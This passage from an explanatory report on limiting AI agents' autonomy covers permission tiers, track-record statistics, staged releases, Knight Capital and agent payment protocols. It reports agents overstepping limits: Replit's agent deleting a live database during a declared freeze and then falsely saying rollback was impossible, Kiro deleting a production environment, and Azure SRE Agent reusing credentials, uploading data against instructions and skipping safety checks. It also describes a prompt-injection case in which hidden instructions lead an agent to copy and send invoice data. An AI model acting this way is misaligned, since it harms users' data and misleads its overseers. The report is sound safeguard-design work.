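| Reasons to reconsider | One outage returns Write to L2; two clean quarters are grounds for Delete L3 | Twenty wrong refunds in a month return Spend to L2 |
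| Expiry | Six months | Three months |

A real matrix lists the accountable person by name as well as job title, and only that person decides whether to raise, lower or renew a level. When a row expires, every level above L2 drops to L2 until that person renews the row. Work can continue, but someone has to approve each action, including reads. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to make people renew the row promptly. It could also produce so many prompts that nobody reads them, and the fallback would then offer little protection.

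Zeltser separates Write from Delete by asking whether the agent can undo every change in the same system with the authority it already has. Disconnecting a computer from the network is a Write because the agent can reconnect it, while stopping a program is a Delete because the program loses whatever it held in memory. If an action belongs to two classes, the lower of their levels applies. If nobody can predict what a piece of code will do, a person must approve each run.

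The test covers only the agent's own changes, not what other people do as a result. Granting someone access to a system counts as a Write because the agent can withdraw the access, even though it can't undo what the person did in the meantime. Zeltser has the team note this under remaining risk. The class alone therefore isn't enough to set the level, and the person filling in the row still has to consider the possible damage.

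A rule has no effect until software or a person enforces it. Zeltser notes that few products can hold one class of action for approval while letting another run without it. A team that can't enforce an autonomy level should lower it to one it can enforce. An agent that works in several workflows needs a separate identity for each, because a shared identity would let it use the most generous workflow's permissions in all of them.

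### Autonomy earned by a good record

Zeltser compares an agent to a junior doctor, who performs procedures under supervision before doing them alone. Other schemes make autonomy easier to lose than to gain. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level of autonomy for each skill. It needs evidence of competence and a person's authorisation to move up, but moves down automatically if its work gets worse. Shajari also allows faster demotion than promotion, and suggests a waiting period so that an agent doesn't keep switching between levels.

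An agent can have a clean record and still pose a serious risk, as with the shop's 1,000 safe price changes. If each run independently has the same chance p of failure, the chance of n runs without one is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so a failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible after n clean runs. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To support a claim that at most one database change in 10,000 is harmful, the shop would need about 30,000 changes without a harmful one.

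The necessary record grows with the possible loss. Suppose the shop will let the agent act alone once it is 95% confident that the average loss is below $1 per action:

| Loss from one failure | Clean runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | 150 | 45 minutes, at 200 refunds an hour |
| $10,000 | 30,000 | About 8 years, at 10 changes a day |
| $1 million | 3 million | More than 800 years, at 10 changes a day |

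An agent can earn autonomy fairly quickly for frequent actions that can do little damage, but not for rare ones that can do a lot. Zeltser's firewall agent could earn permission to delete rules permanently after two error-free quarters, which is only six monthly clean-ups. Six error-free clean-ups can't rule out a failure rate of 39% per clean-up. Each clean-up may include many deletions, but mistakes in the same batch often share a cause, so the deletions shouldn't count as independent trials.

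The firewall record is also weak evidence because an engineer approved every deletion, so it reflects how well the agent and the engineer did together. If the engineer refused three bad deletions, no outage occurred, but the agent would have made three mistakes by itself. A company considering whether to promote an agent should count the harmful actions it proposed as well as those that took effect.

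Even a long track record is evidence only about similar conditions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of statistical limits on the risk from agents with dangerous abilities, warns that such limits rest on assumptions that audits do not test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) cautions against treating repeated attempts at one task as independent trials, and adds that a reported failure rate of 0% is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent whose success in a simulation doesn't show how it would cope when its own orders move the market.

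A change of model can also make the record out of date, and Zeltser would reopen the decision whenever the model changes. The shop would probably replace its model many times in the eight years it needs to make 30,000 database changes. Evidence from one kind of action doesn't apply well to another either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within each class of action, without counting success in one class towards another. It also recommends always requiring approval for some actions.

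Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose a ceiling on an agent's authority that only a new decision by a person can raise. When a person authorises an agent, they set this ceiling and specify which kinds of change to the agent or its task the authorisation covers. A good record can expand the agent's authority only up to the ceiling. If the agent changes in a way the authorisation doesn't cover, the system suspends it, even if its next action is small. These rules protect the company from an agent that produces its own evidence, for example by writing the tests it then passes. At the shop, a good record might raise the refund limit from $20 to $50, but no higher.

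Many companies give agents broad permissions at first and plan to tighten them later. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, in which 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Only 49% could audit everything an agent does, so the rest lack a complete record to use when deciding whether to give an agent more autonomy. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that organisations put off restricting an agent until they understand it better, and that they rarely reach that point.

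### How much autonomy agents have

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) offers some evidence of whether people give agents less freedom when the stakes are higher. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from businesses and developers who build on its models. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk (the harm that could follow if something went wrong) and for autonomy (how independently the agent seemed to be working). Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores within each group.

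About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. That figure is an upper bound, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

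If that last figure is right, a company could require approval for every irreversible action and interrupt people only about once in 125 calls. But Claude judged each call in isolation, so it could have missed harm that built up over several steps. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the possible damage those few actions account for.

Most groups of calls had low risk scores, but their autonomy scores varied widely. Automated cryptocurrency trading, for example, scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. One of them, which involved hiding code to steal access keys, scored 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups were security tests.

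This pattern is consistent with people withholding autonomy from risky actions, but it is weak evidence that they do. High-risk groups were rare at every level of autonomy, so few would score high on both even if people ignored risk. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are relatively easy to find and reverse. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the actions were real. The low risk score for cryptocurrency trading might be reasonable if the trades were simulated, but it looks doubtful if they used real money.

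### Likely mistakes and unlikely disasters

A rule based only on damage can send reviewers to the wrong actions. An action that loses $1 million when it fails, but fails only once in a million times, costs $1 on average, while a $100 refund that is wrong one time in ten costs $10. The formula accounts for this by including the probability of failure, p, but p is often the hardest value to estimate.

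Xu and colleagues tested their risk score on 5,000 records of coding agents. Given a failed run and a successful one, the score would rank the failed run as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same sort of data reached 68%. The probability of failure can also change suddenly. An agent that has handled thousands of emails correctly may fail on the first one that contains an attacker's instructions.

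Software can enforce a maximum on the damage an action can do, so it makes sense to base fixed limits on possible damage and use estimates of likelihood to decide which actions below those limits a reviewer should check.

### Approving a chain one step at a time

The rule can also fail when each step looks harmless. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

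Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. People who also saw the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's steps approved 32.5%. People approved 24.2% when a third version presented the same information as the log but explained the combined effect of the steps, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows."

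Most of the improvement came from showing more information. Whether the summary helped more than the log is uncertain, because the difference was small enough to be chance. People took about 33 seconds to review the summary, compared with 16 for the conventional prompt, and approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. At $60 an hour, the extra time costs about 28 cents. Since the catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, the summary would be worth that cost whenever the average loss without review is more than about 90 cents.

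Software has to trace where each file came from before it can produce such a summary. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a separate test. When the monitor blocked actions automatically, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5%.

### Relabelling

People who find approval inconvenient have a reason to move actions into a lower tier. Suppose a security team adds a quarantine that keeps deleted emails for 30 days, then reclassifies deletion as a reversible Write. If someone later misconfigures the quarantine, the agent will delete emails permanently while deletion is still classified as reversible.

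Zeltser therefore keeps the action in the Delete class, however good the safeguard is. The team may still give it a higher autonomy level because the quarantine makes mistakes recoverable, but the row continues to show that the agent can destroy emails and that its autonomy depends on a working quarantine.

People can relabel actions informally. Claude Code users who let it run any Python program without asking have, in effect, put almost every command in the lowest tier. An employee could also split a $500 refund into ten refunds of $50, which is one reason to set a daily budget.

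Honest disagreement about risk makes relabelling harder to detect. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 actions. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 actions safe and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than this, but someone who wants a lower tier can often make a reasonable case for it. Zeltser suggests letting independent reviewers, such as internal auditors, test the rows, and regularly comparing a sample of the rows with the permissions the software enforces.

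### The cost of waiting

Restricting an agent takes up the reviewer's time and can also delay the work, because an agent that stops for approval while its user is away does nothing until the user returns. Anthropic found that, at companies that adopted auto mode, people who used it produced about 25% more proposed code changes. Those users may have been more productive to begin with, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work.

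Waiting for approval is sometimes dangerous. Suppose an agent detects break-ins and can disconnect an infected computer. One alarm in 20 is false, and disconnecting the wrong computer costs $500, so even perfect review would save an average of only $25 per alarm. If a real attacker does $10,000 of damage while the agent waits for approval, the delay costs an average of $9,500 per alarm. In Zeltser's example for this workflow, the agent at first needs approval for every disconnection. After three months of accurate decisions, it may disconnect up to five workstations without approval when it has high confidence in the alarm, but it still needs approval for servers.

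Anthropic advised regulators in its February study not to require human approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from looser rules, but its users' behaviour gives the advice some support. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions' experience did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Many of them seem to watch the agent and step in instead of approving each action. This works for a long coding task, but nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds it took to delete PocketOS's database.

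## Software deployment

A programming agent can do little lasting harm while it only edits code. Version control, which records every version of the files, lets a developer discard a bad edit in seconds, and no customer runs the code until somebody releases it.

A release to production, the live system that customers use, is much harder to take back. Suppose the online shop's agent releases a faulty version that stores delivery addresses in a new format. The developer can restore the old code in a minute, but that code can't read the addresses customers entered since the release. The faulty version may also have charged cards and sent emails, which version control can't reverse.

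Testing before a release catches some faults. But *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's guide to running large services, points out that test environments never match production exactly, so some faults appear only with real users. In Google's experience, most incidents start with a release of new software or settings.

### The interruption of AWS Cost Explorer

In mid-December 2025, AWS customers in part of mainland China could not use Cost Explorer, which shows what they spend on AWS. Citing four people familiar with the matter, the Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's programming agent, Kiro, make changes to the system. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

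| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role, meaning a set of permissions |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Permissions | Staff treated AI tools as an extension of the user, with the same permissions | The engineer had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | The engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would | Kiro asks its user for authorisation by default |
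| Other incidents | An earlier outage involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | No second event affected AWS |

Both sides accept that the interruption happened, that an AI tool was involved and that the engineer had too much access. Amazon also confirmed the interruption to Reuters. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. In its rebuttal, Amazon does not say whether Kiro chose to delete the environment.

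Neither account makes clear whether the engineer approved Kiro's request for authorisation or someone had turned such requests off. Knowing which happened would show whether a reviewer failed or the company had no reviewer in place. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests that nobody was checking each step.

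Amazon argues that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. Amazon is right about the permissions, since a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whoever attempted it. But the role only allowed the deletion, and a person or agent still had to choose it. Most engineers would hesitate to delete a live environment to fix a fault. An agent that borrows an engineer's role lacks that restraint, but it can take any action the role permits, including those the engineer would never have taken.

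The dispute affects how many roles a company checks next. A company that blames the incident on one person's mistake will correct one role, while a company that blames the agent's inherited access has to examine every role an agent can borrow, including those that have never caused trouble when people used them.

A company can also give an agent less access than the engineer who runs it has. Microsoft, whose own agent can work with AWS systems, notes that AWS access policies can distinguish requests made through AWS's MCP server from direct ones. The company could then let an engineer delete an environment but block the agent from doing so. This restriction fails if the agent can use the engineer's login to send commands directly.

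After the incident, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production and told the Financial Times it had also trained staff. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* says these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error. That inference is weak, because companies add safeguards after human mistakes too. Peer review makes sense under either explanation, though its value depends on how carefully the reviewer looks.

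### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building. Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. According to SaaStr, he had been working with the agent for nine days, and the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Lemkin had declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, to change nothing. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, so the agent still had access to the database. SaaStr had not realised that Replit used a single database for both testing and live data. A test that went wrong could therefore destroy real records.

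The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier state, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025). SaaStr calls the false statement a lie, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. The agent may simply have given a plausible answer without the relevant information.

The answer could have made a temporary loss permanent, because Lemkin might have believed it and started again from nothing instead of restoring the backup. A company should test its backups by restoring them before it relies on them to give an agent more freedom.

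Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases. According to SaaStr, the agent works only in development by default. Replit also improved its restore function and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. SaaStr doubted that this mode would enforce a freeze. Preventing the agent from breaking a freeze requires withdrawing its permission to make changes, whatever mode the user has chosen.

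Replit customers can now return a live database to an earlier point in time. Replit's *Data recovery* lists seven days of history for one plan, so a deletion on that plan may be permanent if nobody notices it within a week.

### Releasing to a few users first

An AI tool can contribute to an outage even if it has no access to production. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026, one of which kept customers from checking out for six hours. Amazon says only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than it should have.

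A limit on how far any change can spread, whoever makes it, would have helped more than restricting the tool's permissions, which would have made no difference because a person made the change. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that a senior Amazon executive promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools.

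Companies usually limit the spread of problems in a new version of their software by releasing it in stages, starting with a small share of users and watching for trouble before continuing. Engineers call the first stage a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas.

Suppose a large retailer takes 60,000 orders an hour, and a faulty release makes 20% of the orders it handles fail. If everyone gets the release and the retailer restores the old version after ten minutes, the loss is:

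60,000 orders × 1/6 hour × 20% = 2,000 failed orders

If only 1% of customers get the release, 20 orders fail instead of 2,000. The table also covers the case where restoring the old version takes two hours.

| Share of customers | Ten-minute rollback | Two-hour rollback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,000 failed orders | 24,000 failed orders |
| 1% | 20 failed orders | 240 failed orders |

The small release reduces the loss a hundredfold, and rolling it back within ten minutes reduces the loss another twelvefold. The ten minutes must include the time it takes to notice the fault.

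Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* describes an error budget, the amount of failure that a service's target allows. If the retailer aims for 99.99% of orders to succeed, its budget is about 4,320 failed orders in a 30-day month. The full release with a ten-minute rollback would use 46% of that budget, and the 1% release would use less than half a percent. Once a team has used up its budget, it makes only urgent fixes until the service has recovered or the month ends. A company could apply the same rule to an agent by suspending its permission to release code after too many failures.

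### How AWS stages a release

AWS described its usual process in a 2020 article, which AWS (2021) included in comments to NIST. A member of the team must approve every change to the code, and the pipeline, the software that carries out the release, blocks anything that nobody has reviewed. The reviewer also considers whether AWS can safely reverse the change. After that, no person has to approve the release:

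1. The pipeline tests the change in several environments that customers don't use. The last of these resembles production as closely as possible. The pipeline also runs old and new versions side by side there, to detect problems such as data that the old version can't read.
2. It releases the change to "one box", typically serving no more than 10% of requests in a region or in one zone of it (a separate group of data centres), and waits at least an hour.
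3. It extends the change through one lightly used region, a zone or smaller unit at a time, and waits at least 12 hours.
4. It moves to a busy region, where customers are likely to exercise all the new code, and then to larger groups of regions. Reaching every region takes four or five working days.

In a typical regional release, the pipeline replaces at most a third of the machines at once. If errors or delays pass a set limit, it restores the old version, often before the engineer on duty has responded. It does not start releases at night or at weekends, when a person would take longer to help.

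These limits suit AI agents well because they work regardless of who wrote the code and don't require anyone to predict which change will fail. In *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding*, Dauginis and Chen expect staged releases to matter more as AI writes more software. Their company, CloudKitchens, already uses canaries for over 80% of its releases.

### Faults that a small release misses

A canary works only if the fault shows up while few people are exposed to it. In ten minutes, 1% of the large retailer's customers place 100 orders. If a fault affects one order in 10,000, there is about a 99% chance that none of those 100 orders fails. The release would pass, and six orders an hour would fail once everyone had it.

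Small companies have too few customers to learn much from a 1% release. The online shop takes 200 orders an hour, so a 1% release would handle two an hour. It would take 50 hours to collect 100 orders, while a 10% release would take five. To get a useful test in a reasonable time, the shop has to expose a larger share of its customers to the new version.

The company also has to choose measurements that would reveal a fault. In the retailer's 1% release, a 20% failure rate in the new version raises the overall failure rate by only 0.2 percentage points, which might not trigger a site-wide alarm. Google therefore compares the new version's errors with the old version's. Even that comparison would not detect the release that overcharged the shop's customers by 50 cents, because every order went through. The shop would need an alarm that compares what customers paid with the listed prices.

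Some changes can bypass staged release. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, released its software gradually but sent configuration changes to 90% of its servers within seconds. Bad configurations caused its global outages on 18 November and 5 December 2025. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system that also releases configuration in stages and can reverse it automatically. An agent that can change configuration therefore needs the same limits as one that writes code.

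If the Financial Times is right that the engineers needed no second approval, the Kiro change probably did not go through a pipeline like the one AWS described in 2020, which blocks unreviewed code. A pipeline's checks cannot protect production from an agent whose credential lets it make changes there directly.

Staging also determines who a mistake harms. In one of its main systems, Cloudflare releases changes to customers on its free plan first. This makes commercial sense, and those customers may well have less at stake, but staging can reduce the total harm while leaving one group with more than its share.

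### Deletions and switches

A gradual release does little to limit the damage from a command that deletes a whole database at once. A delay is more useful, in which the system first makes the data unavailable and destroys it only after a set period. Railway now does this for deletions made through the route that the PocketOS agent used. Anything that depends on the data stops working while the data still exists, so people usually notice in time to restore it. They may not if the data is rarely needed, such as records for an annual tax return. The agent must also lack permission to end the waiting period early.

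A company can also cap the amount one command may delete. If the shop's database rejects any agent command that would remove more than 100 customer records, a badly written clean-up command can delete at most 100 without a person's approval. As with refunds, the shop also needs a limit on the total deleted across all commands.

For new features, current AWS guidance recommends switches called feature flags. A team releases the code with the feature turned off, turns it on later, and can turn it off again without restoring the old version. The shop could, for instance, let its agent turn off a faulty feature without approval but allow only people to turn features on. Turning a feature off doesn't repair data it has already changed.

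### Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates and repairs faults in live computer systems. "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping such systems running. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (August 2026), Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal describe four failures, none involving an attacker, that led the company to redesign the agent.

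In one incident, the agent's access token for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, expired during a test. The agent read its own source code to learn how the login procedure worked, asked a researcher to complete a new login, and saved the new tokens for reuse. In another, the agent had to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. The screenshot was a test image, but it could have been a customer's.

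Microsoft's instructions had forbidden the upload, but the network allowed it. The company now runs the agent's commands in a small virtual machine, a simulated computer separate from the program that controls the agent. The agent can take any action inside the machine, but it can't change the controls, and the machine can connect only to approved destinations.

Real credentials stay outside the machine. When a program on the machine needs to log in, it receives a placeholder. Every outgoing request must pass through a proxy, which exchanges the placeholder for a short-lived credential if the request matches the approved destination and operation. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, so an agent that copied it could not use it later.

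The third failure involved a password that a customer had left in a code repository. The agent quoted it in a report and saved it to memory, with a note never to use it. Keeping Microsoft's own credentials out of the machine doesn't prevent this, because the password arrived as ordinary data. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before the model reads them.

In the fourth case, the agent was supposed to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent should have stopped, but it recalled a similar shutdown that had been safe and went ahead. It had permission to shut the machine down, so neither a sandbox nor a better credential would have prevented the mistake.

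For now, Microsoft lets the agent read freely, requires approval for any change, and forbids deletion. The company is also building a separate program to judge each action by the operation, its target, and whether the evidence for it is current and corroborated. The agent might then restart a test machine unattended but would need approval to run the same command on a critical system. In the fourth failure, the missing checks alone would have been a reason to stop.

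Another layer uses the user's role to determine which tools, credentials and shared memories are available, so a junior employee can't use the agent to do something they could not do themselves. Customers also choose how much access the agent has by default. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, an agent at the "Reader" level can only diagnose problems and must ask for temporary extra permission before it acts.

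Microsoft's evidence consists of these four failures and an explanation of the design, after a year of use in production. Microsoft gives no figures for how often the agent made harmful changes before and after the redesign, or for how many useful actions the new limits block. It also admits to gaps, since closed, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action through another tool that the check did not cover.

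The lack of figures matters less for the network limits and the proxy, because an outsider could test them by attempting a forbidden connection or reusing a placeholder, and a single success would expose a fault. The program that judges risk will sometimes be wrong even when it works as intended, so a company needs to know its catch rate before letting it replace human approval. Microsoft has not published that rate.

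## Finance

Financial losses are measured in money, so a company can cap them directly. For example, an online shop can set its payment software to refuse any refund above $50. The harm from a leaked medical record is harder to cap because it is hard to quantify.

Financial actions are also hard to take back. A firm that buys the wrong shares usually has to sell them at the current market price. A buyer can dispute a card payment, but someone who sends a bank transfer or cryptocurrency to the wrong place often depends on the recipient to return it. IMDA lists payments and permanently deleting data as examples of irreversible actions. Errors accumulate quickly because software can place thousands of orders before a person reviews any of them.

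### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software. The software did not use AI. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that settled the case, explains what went wrong.

Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to stock exchanges. In the days before the incident, Knight installed new code on the router's servers, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once turned Power Peg on. When orders with that setting arrived, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

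Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code, which left Power Peg with nothing to make it stop, and did not retest it. In response to 212 small customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own and would have to buy back.

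Some of the usual safeguards for software releases failed. Knight had installed the code in stages, but the trading scheme it was written for only began on 1 August, so the early stages could not reveal the fault. An internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff removed the new code from the seven working servers. Restoring an old version is usually safe after a bad release, but the old version was the dangerous one in this case, so more orders set off Power Peg.

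### The limit that would have bounded the loss

Knight already had a suitable limit, a $2 million position limit on the internal account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, did not display the limits or raise an alarm, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

The unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion in total, over 3,000 times the account's limit. On average, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, and Knight lost about 7% of their value. If both rates had been constant, an automatic stop would have had roughly these effects:

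| Position at which orders stop | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| No limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures are rough, and the smaller losses are probably too high, because Knight's own trading moved prices against it. But they show that the limit didn't need to be precise. Even a limit of $100 million, fifty times the account's $2 million limit, would have kept the loss to about what Knight had lost in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data. A person watching a screen could not have enforced the $2 million limit, because the position would have passed it in about a second.

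The limit has to apply to the total position, including orders that the firm has sent but the market has not yet filled. A fast program can send a great many orders before the first trades show up in its position. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits that left out these outstanding orders. A cap on the size of each order would not have helped, because the trades averaged only about 100 shares each.

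### Why the check belongs outside the trading program

Most of Knight's checks for erroneous orders ran before the orders reached the router. The 212 customer orders were legitimate and passed those checks, but the router then turned them into millions of orders. Power Peg's counter was inside the router, but a change to the router's code had disabled it. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but didn't send this information to the router.

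A check between the router and the exchanges, with its own record of customers' orders, could have stopped the excess orders no matter what had gone wrong inside the router. An AI agent that trades needs a similar check between it and the broker, like Shajari's checkpoint, because an instruction in the agent's prompt can't enforce a spending limit.

The United States already required checks of this kind under Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers with direct access to the markets. These brokers' controls must be designed to block an order before it leaves the firm if it would exceed a preset limit on total credit or capital, appears to be a duplicate, or has an unreasonable price or size. The broker must have "direct and exclusive control" over them, with limited exceptions (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).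 A broker therefore can't rely only on a customer's trading program to enforce the customer's limit.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

The rule lets each broker set its own thresholds, and a badly chosen one gives little protection. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, reports that some firms set unreasonable limits or relied on outside suppliers' controls without understanding how they worked. It also advises firms to make sure temporary changes to a limit expire. A company might likewise raise an AI agent's limit for one busy day and forget to lower it.

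Knight had reviewed its controls before the incident and concluded that it complied. According to the SEC, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A company that reviews an agent's limits can make the same mistake if it tests each limit but doesn't look for failures that no limit covers.

A firm's capital limit also protects the firm better than it protects others. Knight's trades helped move the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some other investors traded at worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some at better prices.

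### Signed mandates

Online payment systems generally assume that a person clicks "buy". When an agent makes the purchase, the seller and the bank need evidence that someone authorised it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide this evidence, and later donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker.

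AP2 records authority in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and pay. The seller receives a checkout mandate covering the goods, and the companies that handle the payment receive a payment mandate covering the money. The hijacked purchasing agent in the Five Eyes guidance could approve payments without such proof that an authorised person wanted them.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a $300 coffee machine from the online shop, and stays to approve the purchase:

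1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents and price.
2. A "trusted surface" shows the customer the cart and the payment. This is a screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, so the customer can rely on what it displays.
3. The customer approves, for example with a face scan, and the trusted surface signs both mandates. Each contains a code calculated from the shop's record, which ties the payment to that cart and no other.
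4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the customer's digital wallet, which checks it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop checks the mandate against the cart, and its payment processor checks the payment mandate before taking the money.

Suppose the customer wants the machine only if the price drops to $250 or less by Friday, and doesn't want to keep checking. Before leaving, the customer signs "open" mandates that name the machine, the shop, the maximum price and the expiry date. The mandates also contain a key that identifies the agent, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's secret key.

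On Wednesday the price falls to $240. The agent fills a cart, writes "closed" mandates for that exact purchase and signs them itself. The wallet checks the amount and the recipient against the customer's open payment mandate, and the shop checks the item against the open checkout mandate. If the agent had tried to pay $300, the wallet should have refused. AP2 requires ordinary code to make these checks, even at a company that uses agents for other work. If the shop can't tell which of several models the customer meant, it can require the customer to come back and choose.

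### Counting purchases

These limits work only if the agent can't keep reusing the same mandate. If a customer allows repeat purchases, the mandate can include a total budget, and whoever checks the payments must keep a running total. If the mandate covers a single purchase, AP2 forbids the agent to sign a second one unless it has proof that the first was rejected. The wallet, the card network and the payment processor may refuse duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. If none of them keeps count, a hijacked agent might buy four machines for $960 on a mandate meant for one. Knight had the same weakness, because the only count that could have stopped its router was inside the router itself.

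A programmer could also get the limits wrong because the documentation is inconsistent about units. It defines the maximum for one payment in cents, but its example, 100.50, appears to be in dollars, as does its example of a total budget. A programmer who confused the two units would set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

### Limited payment tokens

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published in September 2025, puts spending limits in the payment token. When a customer confirms a purchase in a chat, the company that runs the agent asks a payment provider for a token that refers to a particular checkout and works for one seller, up to a maximum amount, until a set time. The seller charges the token and never receives the customer's card number.

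For the coffee machine, a token might allow the shop to charge up to $300 within the next hour. If someone steals the token, they can't spend it elsewhere. But in the protocol's original form, the customer doesn't sign a separate statement of which goods the agent may buy. The token therefore limits the loss as effectively as a payment mandate would, but it is weaker evidence in a dispute over whether the customer asked for that machine.

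### Who pays when the agent errs

Neither a mandate nor a token settles who bears a loss. An earlier version of AP2 lists the evidence available in common disputes, but notes that each payment network will set its own liability rules. For the coffee machine, the likely results are:

| What happened | What the signed records show | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose the wrong machine and the customer approved the cart | The customer signed for that machine | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
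| The agent paid $300 under a $250 mandate | The purchase broke the customer's limit | The shop or a payment company, since they should have refused it |
| The agent bought a machine that met the conditions but wasn't what the customer had in mind | The purchase was within the limits | The customer, unless the shop accepts returns |
| The shop took the money and sent nothing | There is a valid order but no proof of delivery | The shop |

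The last column is inferred from the evidence, and consumer law or a card network's rules could change the result. The third case is likely to cause the most trouble, because a vague signed mandate gives the agent more room to make mistakes and gives the shop proof that the customer allowed them. Customers are better protected if the mandate names the exact product as well as the price.

The earlier version of AP2 argues that responsibility should nearly always fall on the user, the merchant or the card issuer. It leaves out the agent's developer, although it also raises the question of whether the developer should be accountable. If developers are never held responsible for their agents' mistakes, they have less reason to prevent them.

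### What financial regulators expect

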